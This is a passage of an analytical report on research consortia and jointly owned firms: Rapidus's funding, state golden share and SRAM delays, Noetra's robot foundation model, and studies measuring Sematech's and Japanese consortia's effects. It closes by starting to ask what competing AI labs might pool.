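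Natcast, which depended almost entirely on one department, closed less than two years after its first agreement. If Flanders had stopped paying IMEC in 2023, IMEC would have lost about a sixth of its income, which would have hurt its long-term research but probably not closed it. A new institute cannot start in that position, because companies will not pay much until it has equipment and results to offer. IMEC took about ten years to get half its income from non-government sources. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, had recommended a similar path for the new centre, which would rely on public money for five years, increasingly on participation fees for the next five, and on direct work for companies after that.

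A longer contract might not have saved Natcast, since the Commerce Department declared the existing one void. Clearer authority from Congress to create Natcast would have removed the legal objection, and funding from several governments would have made losing one funder less damaging. IMEC's new pilot line has two public funders as well as its industrial partners, but in its first decade IMEC had little protection except that successive Flemish governments were willing to keep funding it.

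## Rapidus and Noetra as jointly owned companies

Sematech's members used the results of their joint research to make their own chips, and IMEC's partners do the same. Japan has recently gone further by backing two new companies that are jointly owned by many existing ones and are meant to supply products themselves. Rapidus, which eight companies founded in 2022, plans to manufacture advanced chips. Noetra, which began full-scale work in July 2026, is developing an AI model for robots.

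### From a shared laboratory to a shared firm

A joint company keeps the technology it develops, and its owners gain through dividends, a rising share price or a dependable supplier. This prevents one kind of free riding, because a firm that hasn't paid cannot simply use the technology. But a carmaker that wants Japanese chips can buy them without owning shares, so it would rather let other companies put up the capital.

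Leaving is also harder than it was for Sematech's members. A shareholder can refuse to invest more, but it has to find a buyer for its shares to recover the money it has already invested. A joint company also has to keep finding customers, whereas a research project can finish after five years and count as a success.

A jointly owned company's effect on competition depends on what its owners contribute. If they hand over existing businesses, as the parents of Renesas did, buyers have fewer sellers to choose from. Buyers gain a seller if the owners contribute only money and none of them made the product before.

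### Who owns Rapidus

Rapidus wants to be a foundry, manufacturing other companies' designs for advanced logic chips, which carry out a computer's calculations. None of its eight founders makes such chips. Two of them, Kioxia and Sony, are large chipmakers, but Kioxia makes memory and Sony mainly makes image sensors.

In February 2026 all eight founders invested again, along with 24 other companies. The investors listed in Rapidus (2026) include likely customers, such as Fujitsu and Honda, and suppliers, such as Canon, Fujifilm and the local electricity company. Dai Nippon Printing is both an owner and a subcontractor on Rapidus's state-funded research. Nine of the 32 investors in this private round are banks, including the Development Bank of Japan, which is affiliated with the government.

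Rival chipmakers have not pooled their work in Rapidus, though the common label "consortium", used in Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*, may suggest that they have. Some of the owners compete with each other in cars, telephone services or banking, but Rapidus does not ask them to share anything in those fields. The owners had no competing 2-nanometre processes to combine and no duplicate research to stop. Rapidus is therefore weak evidence on whether rivals can be persuaded to share what they know.

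Because there are no rivals among the owners, none of them has a process to hide from the others, unlike AT&T at Sematech. The disadvantage is that none of the founders knew how to make the product, and none depends on Rapidus for its survival. Sony, Denso and Toyota have also backed a factory in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, that belongs to a venture led by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that Rapidus hopes to challenge.

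### Where the money comes from

The 32 companies paid 167.6 billion yen, an average of about 5 billion yen ($33 million) each. That is a modest investment for most of them, and the state has put in far more.

| Source of money | Billion yen |
|---|---|
| Founding capital, 2022 | 7.35 |
| Private companies, February 2026 | 167.6 |
| State equity, February 2026 | 100 |
| State equity, June 2026 | 150 |
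| **Total capital** | **424.95** |
| State research support, fiscal 2022 to 2026 | Up to 2,354 |
| Further state support under consideration for fiscal 2027 | About 300 |

The total for capital comes from Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). The research figure is the sum of the yearly ceilings in *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定*, a document from Japan's industry ministry (METI) on its latest support for Rapidus. The ceilings rise from 70 billion yen in fiscal 2022 to 802.5 billion in fiscal 2025, then fall to 631.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Japan's fiscal year starts in April, so fiscal 2027 ends in March 2028. Most of this money is for making the chips, and the rest is for packaging, which connects several chips in one unit.

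Published totals differ because they include different items. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026) gives 2.454 trillion yen, apparently by adding the first 100 billion yen of state equity to the research support. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) gives about 2.9 trillion yen, which matches the sum of the research support, all the state equity and the money planned for fiscal 2027.

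If the state pays up to its ceilings through fiscal 2026, private companies will have supplied about 6 percent of Rapidus's money. They supplied half of Sematech's and probably more than half of the VLSI project's. Members of those consortia had to believe in the research enough to pay for it, whereas Rapidus's private owners have risked little.

Public and private funding promised to Rapidus so far totals about 3.1 trillion yen, nearly 2 trillion short of the roughly 5 trillion that, according to Tom's Hardware, it will need to reach stable production of 2-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware puts the company's total investment over its lifetime at more than 7 trillion yen. Argus Media reports that Rapidus is seeking around 1 trillion yen in private equity and more than 2 trillion in other private financing.

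### The state's votes and vetoes

Japan's parliament had to change the law before the state could buy shares in Rapidus. In April 2025 it passed an amendment with the company in mind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government to Demand "Golden Share" in Semiconductor Firm Rapidus*. The government now accounts for 59 percent of the capital, which would normally give it control. To leave the company under private management, the government divided its investment into three kinds of share. Ordinary shares carry votes, the second kind carries votes only if the business deteriorates, and the third, a golden share, lets the government veto major decisions however few votes it has.

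| Circumstances | State's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Normal business | 11.5% |
| Trouble, under the terms of February 2026 | Up to 40% |
| Trouble, after the second investment in June 2026 | Up to 60% |

The February terms come from Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* and the June terms from a later Jiji Press report. The first describes the trigger as worsening management and the second as financial trouble, so much may depend on how strictly the government reads the clause. The veto covers the appointment of directors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that it also covers share transfers and technology partnerships.

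Shares give a government more lasting influence than a grant does. The US government lost most of its influence over Sematech when it stopped funding the consortium, but the Japanese government could still stop Rapidus from passing its technology to a foreign company after the subsidies end. Taxpayers would also receive part of any profit. Rapidus plans to list on the stock market in fiscal 2031, and the government could then sell some of its shares.

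The arrangement is less reassuring if Rapidus does badly. Suppose it runs out of money in 2029 and the private owners want to sell the factory to TSMC. The government could veto the sale, take 60 percent of the votes and keep the company going at public expense. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed, so private owners may well expect a rescue. That makes investing safer for them but gives them less reason to press managers about costs.

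The state's stake is likely to grow. Rapidus leases its buildings and equipment from NEDO, a government agency, and was supposed to buy them by fiscal 2027. The government now plans to pay for buildings and machines over the next two fiscal years and give them to Rapidus in return for shares. This would spare Rapidus a bill it could not easily pay. If the property were worth a hypothetical 500 billion yen, the state would have contributed 81 percent of the capital.

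### Technology from IBM and IMEC

Rapidus got its process from IBM, which was not one of its founders. IBM had announced a 2-nanometre process in 2021 and agreed in December 2022 to develop it further with Rapidus. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to Albany in 2023 and 2024 to learn the process, and about 80 of them later moved to the company's site at Chitose, in Hokkaido, to prepare it for production. IBM's Japanese subsidiary has since become a shareholder.

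Rapidus also joined IMEC's core partner programme in April 2023. METI says IMEC is helping Rapidus develop patterning with extreme ultraviolet light, and Rapidus is counting on IMEC's research for its next generation of chips, at 1.4 nanometres. A jointly owned company can thus still need a neutral institute. The companies Rapidus most needs to catch up with, TSMC and Samsung, also share in the research at IMEC.

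### From a working transistor to a working chip

The pilot line at Chitose started in April 2025, and that July Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre prototype. The prototype uses "gate-all-around" transistors. A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current on and off. In this design the gate surrounds the current's path, so less current leaks when the switch is off. The transistors had the expected electrical properties, but Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) reports that the company's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many chips worked. A year later Rapidus had still not published a yield.

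Rapidus has made working transistors but has reportedly had more trouble combining them into cells of SRAM, a fast type of memory built into processors (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). SRAM is made from the same transistors as the rest of the chip, and an advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. Even if only one in 100 million fails, a chip with 200 million cells will have two bad ones on average. Manufacturers add spare cells, which can compensate for a few failures but not many.

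In November 2026, people familiar with the matter said that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM. According to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), the company had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least several months behind. Rapidus replied that its research was confidential and that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, as EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported the same day.

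On December 3 Rapidus postponed production of high-performance chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later. It will still start making standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. A spokesperson explained that AI was advancing so quickly that potential customers now wanted more demanding chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

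The delay concerns the process design kit, the set of rules and data that customers need to design a chip for a particular factory. Rapidus had planned to release both a standard and a high-performance kit in fiscal 2026. Citing the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) puts the expected release of the standard kit in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028.

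Customers may have become more demanding, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *研发卡壳，日本"芯片国家队"推迟出货* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 环球网 that also draws on Nikkei, mentions difficulties with production methods and slow progress on memory cells. Standard chips need memory cells too, so the remaining target for fiscal 2027 is also at risk. Rapidus could meet that target without selling much, because the large orders will probably be for the high-performance chips.

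### The search for customers

Koike said in February 2026 that Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them preliminary prices. By July none had signed a contract for large volumes. Tenstorrent, a Canadian designer of AI chips, had agreed to develop one with Rapidus, and Fujitsu was considering Rapidus for a processor around 2029. The government is also trying to create demand. It will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to 76 billion yen to develop AI chips that they are expected to have made at Rapidus, according to a brief news item, gmt8press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). Both companies are shareholders in Rapidus, so the state is supporting the factory, two of its owners and some of its first orders.

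Rapidus needs large orders because most of a chip factory's costs are fixed. It plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month and reach 25,000 within a year. If its fixed costs were 30 billion yen a month (an invented figure), they would come to 5 million yen per wafer at the lower volume and 1.2 million at the higher one. If orders stayed small, Rapidus would have to charge much more, which would drive customers away, or lose money on every wafer.

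Rapidus's supporters argue that chip buyers need an alternative to TSMC and that Japan needs its own secure source of chips. They also expect Rapidus to be quick. It processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches and collects data from each one, which should help engineers find faults sooner and let small customers get their chips faster. In October Akazawa said the government was ready to support the company until it could cover its own costs.

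Sceptics point out that TSMC has spent decades improving its processes. TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and Samsung was also making them that year. Rapidus will be about two years behind even if its standard chips arrive on time, and it has no second factory to use if anything goes wrong.

The Kumamoto venture weakens the supporters' case. Its first factory has made older types of chip since December 2024, and a second should make 3-nanometre chips around 2028, so Japan can have fairly advanced production at home with much less technical risk. Rapidus would add Japanese control over the technology, and the public has to decide whether that is worth trillions of yen. That control would help in a crisis, when a supply that depends on decisions made in Taiwan could fail, but Rapidus will provide it only if its process works.

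### Noetra brings in actual rivals

Noetra has a better claim than Rapidus to unite competitors. SoftBank led its creation, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews 科技新報's *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026), and METI selected Noetra for support on June 30, 2026. Sony, NEC and Honda are the other core members. Noetra's listed participants include three makers of industrial robots (Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries) and three makers of machine tools (DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak). NEC, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI all develop their own AI. All five core companies of the VLSI project have joined, as has Oki, which lost its place in that project. Toyota and NTT, which helped found Rapidus, are not on the list.

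The company is developing a foundation model, a large general model that other firms can adapt to their own tasks. A conventional factory robot repeats programmed movements. A robot using a model of how physical objects behave might be able to pick up a part it had never handled.

| Fiscal year | What Noetra plans to have |
|---|---|
| 2026 | A first model that can reason, follow instructions and understand Japanese well |
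| 2028 | A model that handles text, images, video and sound together |
| 2030 | A model that understands space and the physical properties of things |

The state will provide up to 1 trillion yen over five years. The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* reports that the money comes from bonds Japan issues to pay for its shift to cleaner energy. Noetra's announcement does not give each owner's stake, so the balance between public and private money is unclear.

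Noetra's own computing centre in Sakai, near Osaka, will use 140 megawatts of power. Construction should begin in April 2027 and finish in time for a June 2028 opening. Until then, the company will use Japanese providers' computers. The schedule is tight because the second model is due at the end of fiscal 2028, only about nine months after the centre opens.

Noetra's borrowed engineers will also receive research results from thirteen universities and institutes, including Oxford and Cambridge. The research will cover five subjects, such as image generation and cooperation between people and robots. AIST, the national research institute that lends Noetra some of its staff, will pass on the results, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

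### Is a robot model a good bet?

Noetra's backers chose robots because they think Japan has fallen too far behind in other kinds of AI. American and Chinese companies keep spending huge sums on the most advanced general models, and the Chinese technology site 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026) says Japan finds it increasingly hard to catch up. In industrial robots, by contrast, Japanese companies have close to 70 percent of the world market, along with decades of factory experience and the data from it. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, calls the project a last chance for Japan. METI wants 10 million AI-powered robots at work in 18 fields by 2040.

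The Next Web is more doubtful. Japan's earlier attempts at a national chatbot attracted few users, and many well-funded national AI schemes have never led to a working product. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, praised Japan's factory knowledge as a national treasure at the launch, but his company is selling Noetra the chips. A large share of the robot market doesn't guarantee success in robot software either, since building a precise mechanical arm takes different skills from training a large model. Still, a general model from abroad may lack the data that Japanese factories hold, and that data is Noetra's best chance of making something its competitors cannot.

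### What the owners keep to themselves

The owners will share the foundation model and build their own products on it. NEC plans specialised models for its customers, Honda is interested in vehicles and robots, and Sony wants to use what it learns in entertainment and semiconductors. Factory data complicates this division between shared and separate work because it falls on both sides.

Fanuc and Yaskawa, for instance, may each have recordings of robots failing at a delicate task. If both gave theirs to Noetra, the shared model would improve, but each would also be helping its competitor build a better robot. Each would do best if it kept its own recordings and used a model trained on the other's. SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, expects industrial data to be a key source of competitive strength, which gives companies a good reason not to share it. Noetra promises a secure environment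 within Japan for using such data, which could protect the recordings from outsiders. A company could also adapt the shared model privately, but the improvement would then stay with that company.

Noetra also plans to offer its models widely to Japanese companies, subject to the country's foreign trade law. A robot maker could therefore use them without investing in Noetra. Since taxpayers are paying, wide access is easier to defend than the head start Sematech gave its members, but it leaves owners with less to gain from contributing. Their advantages may be limited to influence over the research and the experience their engineers bring back.

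SoftBank's position could also create a conflict of interest. It led the project, it will supply AI infrastructure to Noetra, and Tamba has worked there. The Next Web reports that he has left SoftBank, while *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, says he is still an executive there. If he is, the other owners have reason to ask whose interests he will put first when Noetra negotiates the price of computing with SoftBank.

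### Consortium, joint company or national champion?

A national champion is a company that a government picks and supports as its country's main competitor in an industry. A jointly owned company can also be one, because the term describes a company's relationship with the state.

| | Sematech | Rapidus | Noetra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Research and better machines for its members | Chips for sale | An AI model for other firms to build on |
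| Where researchers come from | Many on loan from members | Its own staff | Mostly on loan from owners and a national institute |
| Do members or owners compete in its field? | Yes | No | Yes, many of them |
| Government's part | About half the budget until 1996 | 59% of the capital, most of the other funds and a veto | Up to 1 trillion yen |

Rapidus is formally a joint company, but in practice it is a national champion. It has its own factory and staff, the state supplies nearly all the money, and its private owners are mostly potential customers, suppliers and lenders. It has not combined any existing makers of advanced logic chips, so it does not reduce competition as Renesas did. If it succeeds, buyers will have another foundry to choose from.

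Noetra is legally a joint company too, but for now it works much more like a research consortium. Its owners lend it their engineers, share the technology and intend to keep competing in what they build with it. It is also something of a national champion, because METI chose a single group to receive so much money. Noetra could become an ordinary competitor if it starts selling finished robot software, perhaps because state support runs out and it needs income. NEC and the robot makers would then be lending engineers to a company competing for their customers.

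## What the measurements show about research consortia

It is too early to measure what Rapidus and Noetra have achieved, but economists have had decades to study older consortia. They have compared what members and other firms spent on research, counted their patents, and asked companies what they earned. Most of these studies find that members gained, though usually not much, and in all of them it is hard to prove that the consortium was the cause.

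### Did Sematech's members spend more or less?

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about Sematech's purpose against its members' research spending. The commitment hypothesis is that members fund more of the research whose results leak to other firms, which would raise their total research spending, including dues. The sharing hypothesis is that they avoid duplicating each other's work, which would lower it. Dues were about 1 percent of chip sales, so commitment could raise total spending by at most 1 percent of sales, while sharing could lower it by several times that amount.

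The data came from the accounts of 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993. The sample was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors, so it excluded IBM and AT&T and covered only six of Sematech's fourteen members. The table gives average research spending as a share of sales.

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Sematech members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

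Sematech members' research spending rose by 0.9 percentage points and other companies' by 3.9. New companies that entered the industry in the 1980s and spent heavily on research may partly explain this difference. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past and controlled for its age, its spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry. They found that membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. A reduction of 1.4 percent of sales means that the members in the sample spent about $300 million less in 1991 than they would have without Sematech.

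In their formula for a member's useful research, a fall of that size means each dollar of Sematech's budget replaced about 9 cents of research at each member. A member could therefore cut about $2.40 of its own research for every dollar it paid in dues, because the other members and the government also funded the budget.

### Efficiency, or public money in place of private?

Lower spending is a benefit only if the members still learned as much. If they spent less because they stopped duplicating each other's experiments, the saving was a gain in efficiency. But the government may instead have paid for work the members would have done anyway, in which case taxpayers subsidized the companies and got no additional research.

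The government contributed about $100 million a year, so this kind of substitution can account for only about a third of the estimated fall. If the estimate is right, the rest was either duplicate research that members avoided or research that nobody did. Rivals who coordinate their spending may agree to do less research, so a fall in spending does not by itself show that they shared anything.

Irwin and Klenow tried to tell these possibilities apart by measuring what the members got for their money. Members' output per worker grew faster after 1988, but it varied so much from company to company that they could draw no conclusion. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with those of other companies, far more than a research saving of 1.4 percent could produce, so something else must have been helping them too. Irwin and Klenow also surveyed all fourteen members. Of the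 five that replied, three said that Sematech had not changed their total research spending and two said it had let them spend less.

### The Sematech estimate on a second look

Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang reanalyzed the same data in *SEMATECH Revisited* and could not reproduce many of the published results. The original article had swapped its results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. It also contained what looks like a misplaced decimal point. The estimate that weighted all companies equally, reported as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been a fall of 0.01, which is practically nothing. A second estimate, which gave large companies more weight, showed a fall of 1.53 points and held up.

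The sample also included 12 companies, out of 71, that did not make or design semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad-based chipmakers, a group that includes all six members, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. When they added more specialised chipmakers, the estimate that gave more weight to large companies again showed a clear fall of about 1.5 points. They then added 46 companies and five more years of data, which should have made the estimate more precise but made it less so. One likely reason is that Sematech kept changing its programme, so there was no single effect to find. They conclude that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that the statistical model used in both studies fits the industry poorly.

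They also reject Irwin and Klenow's view that a consortium formed to share research needs no subsidy, partly because it assumes that joint research merely replaces the members' own. In an invented example, two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before they can spend $40 million on separate products that will each earn $90 million. Alone, neither will start, because it would pay $100 million to earn $90 million. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $70 million and both go ahead, so sharing raises their total research spending from nothing to $140 million. Nobody has established whether Sematech's research mostly replaced its members' own or led them to do more.

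Flamm and Wang also looked at equipment suppliers. Those that joined Sematech's sister organisation for suppliers generally seemed to spend slightly more on research than those that did not, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### What members thought they earned

Another way to judge a consortium is to add up the benefits of its individual projects. *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) does this for a sample of Sematech projects finished by April 1993 and calculates the members' rate of return. For example, a company that pays $10 million for a project and saves $12 million a year later earns a return of 20 percent.

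The savings were hard to value. According to *SEMATECH Revisited*, members had never tracked the benefits consistently, so their figures were partly guesswork. When a company was unwilling to guess, Link and his colleagues entered a benefit of zero, so they thought their results were probably too low. But companies can also guess too high. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year, and outsiders could not check how much of this it would have saved on its own.

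A sample of finished projects may also leave out those that Sematech abandoned. A good return for members is not necessarily a good one for the country. If a project costs $10 million and saves its members $8 million, it loses money overall. But if the government pays half, the members spend $5 million to save $8 million and report a return of 60 percent.

Still, few consortia have had even this much scrutiny. Link and Finan remark in a companion study, *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, that the returns to a consortium's members had rarely been documented.

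### Japan's consortia, measured in patents

*Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, by Mariko Sakakibara (not the Sakakibara who studied the VLSI laboratory), describes a list of 237 government-sponsored consortia between 1959 and 1992, involving 1,171 companies. In a survey Sakakibara published in 1997, 398 senior research managers whose companies had joined consortia mentioned benefits such as better-trained researchers and greater awareness of research, but seldom mentioned products. They rated the typical project a modest success and did not think it critical to their competitive position. Their answers are opinions, but managers whose companies had chosen to take part had no obvious reason to play down the results. Sakakibara also found no clear link between an industry's consortia and its competitiveness.

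Patents are a less subjective measure. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that frequent participants did more research and were more productive at it. For each additional project a company joined in a year, its patents per unit of research spending rose by 4 to 8 percent. They attributed part of the gain to knowledge that passed between members.

These companies increased their research spending, whereas Sematech's members seem to have cut theirs. Differences in membership may explain this. Sakakibara finds that members of Japanese consortia spent more when they had different technical knowledge and sold different products, presumably because they had more to learn and less to fear from each other. Companies with similar skills were more interested in sharing costs. Sematech's members were closer to this second group, since they all made chips and had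 many of the same manufacturing problems.

Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura found a larger gain in a study of Japanese robot technology. Companies' research in that field became 13 percent more productive after they cooperated with the government, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a research group in Washington. Robots are one of Japan's strongest industries, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

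### A gain of 63 percent or 5 percent

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes that matched each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the patents that members took out in those classes before, during and after the project, and did the same for comparable companies that had not joined.

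After a consortium began, both members and the other companies patented more in its field, but members' patenting grew more. In the simplest comparison, members applied for about 63 percent more patents than the other companies in the year the consortium started, after adjusting for how many each had filed before. Joint research is unlikely to have produced much that soon, so companies probably joined consortia in fields where they were already expanding.

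A stricter comparison, which measured each company in each field against its own usual level, reduced the estimated gain from membership to about 5 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the smaller one counts American patents. Japanese companies translated and rewrote applications for the United States only when they thought an idea was promising, so these patents are probably a better measure of useful research. Even so, the difference shows how misleading a simple comparison of members with non-members can be.

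The timing of the patents also suggests that members behaved strategically. Members' lead in patenting narrowed to about 14 percent by the eighth year after the start, then jumped to 86 percent in the ninth. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years. For most of the period, patents that came directly from the joint work usually belonged to the consortium, so a company with a good idea had a reason to wait until the project ended and file under its own name. The delay could also have arisen without any strategy, if companies needed a few years to develop the results themselves. Either way, an evaluation made when the consortia closed would have underrated them.

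### Which consortia did best

To find out which features of a consortium mattered, Branstetter and Sakakibara needed a measure of how easily knowledge could pass between its members. They used the similarity of the members' patents. If two companies hold patents in several fields, their technical closeness is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √[(a₁² + a₂² + …)(b₁² + b₂² + …)]

where a₁ and b₁ are the two companies' patents in the first field, a₂ and b₂ those in the second, and so on. A company with 30 patents in lithography and 40 in materials has a closeness of 0.96 to one with 40 and 30. Its closeness to a company that patents only in engines is zero.

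The measure of competition between consortium members was how often they met in 591 product markets. If a company sells ten products and another member competes with it in two of them, the figure is 0.2. The figure can differ for the other member, since a small specialist may face a giant in its only market while the giant sells in many others. Data on the other features came from the survey of managers, which covered fewer consortia.

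| Feature of the consortium | Link with members' patenting |
|---|---|
| Members work in similar technical fields | Clearly positive, in every test |
| Research is basic rather than applied | Clearly positive, in a smaller sample |
| Members compete in the same products | Negative in most tests, but often too weak to rule out chance |
| Research is centralised, for example in a joint laboratory | None that they could detect |
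| Members come from many industries | Negative alone, but not clearly so once the other features are included |
| Budget is large | Very small |

The first two features had substantial effects. By the study's estimates, a consortium whose members were closer in technology by 0.21, a typical difference between consortia, produced about 14 percent more American patents per member. A typical difference in how basic the research was went with about 38 percent more Japanese patents. The result for technical closeness is more reliable because it held in comparisons of the same company in different consortia and of different companies in the same consortium. The study could not make both comparisons for basic research because every member of a consortium had the same score.

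These results broadly agree with the economic theory, in which cooperation does the most good where knowledge spills over easily. The best partners would be companies that understand each other's research but sell different things. This is hard to arrange because firms with the same technology tend to end up in the same markets. Basic research makes it easier by delaying competition between them. The evidence on competition is weaker than the theory would suggest, perhaps because the number of markets companies share is a crude measure of how intensely they compete.

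The result for centralisation does not support the idea that a consortium needs a joint laboratory like the VLSI project's. That laboratory may still have been useful, since a few survey questions may not capture how well researchers from rival companies worked together.

Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. They may be right, but their spending figures are rough. They did not know how each budget was divided, so they had to assume that every member got an equal share every year. Companies also ran their own research alongside the projects they thought most promising, and nobody recorded what it cost. Money may therefore have mattered more than the study could show.

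### American joint ventures that lost money

The results that cast the most doubt on research consortia come from the Advanced Technology Program, through which the US government paid half the cost of joint research projects in the 1990s and early 2000s. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) uses a 2004 survey of 397 companies in 142 of these ventures. The companies had to answer as a condition of the grant, so almost all did, which avoids the usual problem that satisfied members are more likely to reply.

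By 2004 the companies' revenue from new products came to only 9 percent of the projects' original budgets, and barely a fifth of the companies had earned anything. To break even, the projects would have needed future revenue of 13 times what they had earned so far. Recent projects might still have done well, but even those that began between 1991 and 1995 would have needed future revenue of almost nine times what they had already earned.

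Companies paid their half of the budget and spent about another dollar of their own for every federal dollar, so the grants do not seem to have simply replaced private money. Adams and Link think some of this extra spending was preparation for later projects, which would not bring in revenue from the current one.

Adams and Link blame the poor returns mainly on rivalry. Partners did research together but developed and sold their products separately. Nearly a third of the companies said intellectual property from the venture had gone unprotected, and these companies obtained fewer patents. Companies also had lower revenue when their partners had spent more on developing the results. Companies did better if their most important partner was a customer, who would also gain from the product, but those whose most important partner was a competitor did not do measurably worse. This was a weak test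 because few companies were in that position, but it means Adams and Link inferred much of the harm they attribute to rivalry rather than observing it directly.

Revenue is a harsh standard for research that was meant to be precompetitive, because it leaves out lower production costs, knowledge that companies used elsewhere, and any value customers gained beyond the price they paid. Adams and Link also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how the same companies would have fared without the ventures.

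How successful a consortium looks depends greatly on the measure used. Sakakibara and Branstetter had earlier applied their patent methods to consortia in the same American programme. Sakakibara reports that they found participants' research became more productive, especially if the partners were close in technology. The two results are compatible, because a venture can produce good research and patents that its members never turn into profitable products. Sematech and the Japanese consortia might also look less successful if someone had added up their sales in the same way.

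### Who joins, and who is left to compare

Companies decide whether to join a consortium, and governments decide whom to invite. Sakakibara (2002), in *Formation of R&D consortia*, studied which of 312 Japanese companies joined between 1969 and 1992. Companies joined more often if they were in less competitive industries, had strong research, or had been in consortia before. Such companies would probably have outperformed the rest anyway, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is likely to suffer from selection bias.

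Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing a company with its own past, as Irwin and Klenow did, or by following it from one consortium to another. These methods remove differences that stay the same over time, such as a good laboratory, but not differences in plans. If a company joins a laser consortium because it has decided to double its research on lasers, its patents will rise after it joins, and nothing in its earlier record will predict the rise. Irwin and Klenow looked for something that would influence whether a company joined without otherwise affecting its research spending. They tried company size, but it predicted membership poorly.

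The other recurring problem is that a successful consortium also affects the companies outside it. Sematech helped to improve machines that any chipmaker could eventually buy. If it lowered its members' costs by 7 percent and other chipmakers' costs by 5 percent, a comparison of the two groups would show an effect of only 2 percentage points. When Japanese companies outside a consortium also began to patent more in its field, they may have been learning from its results, or the field may simply have been promising.

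A chip industry with no consortium would make a better comparison, but none of any size existed. Japan had its VLSI project before Sematech, and Europe began its own programmes in the 1980s. Each of these also affected competitors abroad. Choosing members by lottery would deal with selection bias, but there would still be no American chip industry unaffected by Sematech to use as a comparison.

### How much weight each finding bears

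| Study | Comparison | Main finding | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow | Six Sematech members and 65 other American companies | Membership cut research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales | Light, because of errors in the published results |
| *SEMATECH Revisited* | The same data, corrected and extended | Spending probably fell, by an uncertain amount | Moderate on the direction, light on the size |
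| Link and colleagues | Costs and benefits of selected Sematech projects | A rate of return for members, which the researchers thought too low | Light, because it rests on members' own guesses |
| Sakakibara | None; 398 replies from Japanese managers | Modest benefits, mostly in training and awareness | Moderate on how members felt, light on results |
| Branstetter and Sakakibara, first study | Japanese companies that joined more or fewer consortia | 4 to 8 percent more patents per unit of research spending for each extra project | Moderate |
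| Branstetter and Sakakibara, second study | Members and non-members, and the same companies in different consortia | A gain of about 5 percent, and better results with technical closeness and basic research | The most of any study here, except on product competition |
| ITIF, on robot research | Japanese companies before and after cooperating with government | A productivity gain of 13 percent | Light, because it covers one field |
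| Adams and Link | Costs and revenues of 142 American ventures | Revenue of 9 percent of budgets by 2004 | Substantial on early revenue, light on the cause |

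## What competing AI labs could pool without merging

In Branstetter and Sakakibara's study of Japanese consortia, joint research went best when the members understood each other's technology and worked on basic questions. The frontier AI labs easily meet the first condition. The second is harder because a finding about how models learn may improve a product within months. How much they could pool therefore depends on the work. A lab can share a result fairly easily if it gains little from keeping it to itself and sharing it gives away little else.

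### Threats and incidents

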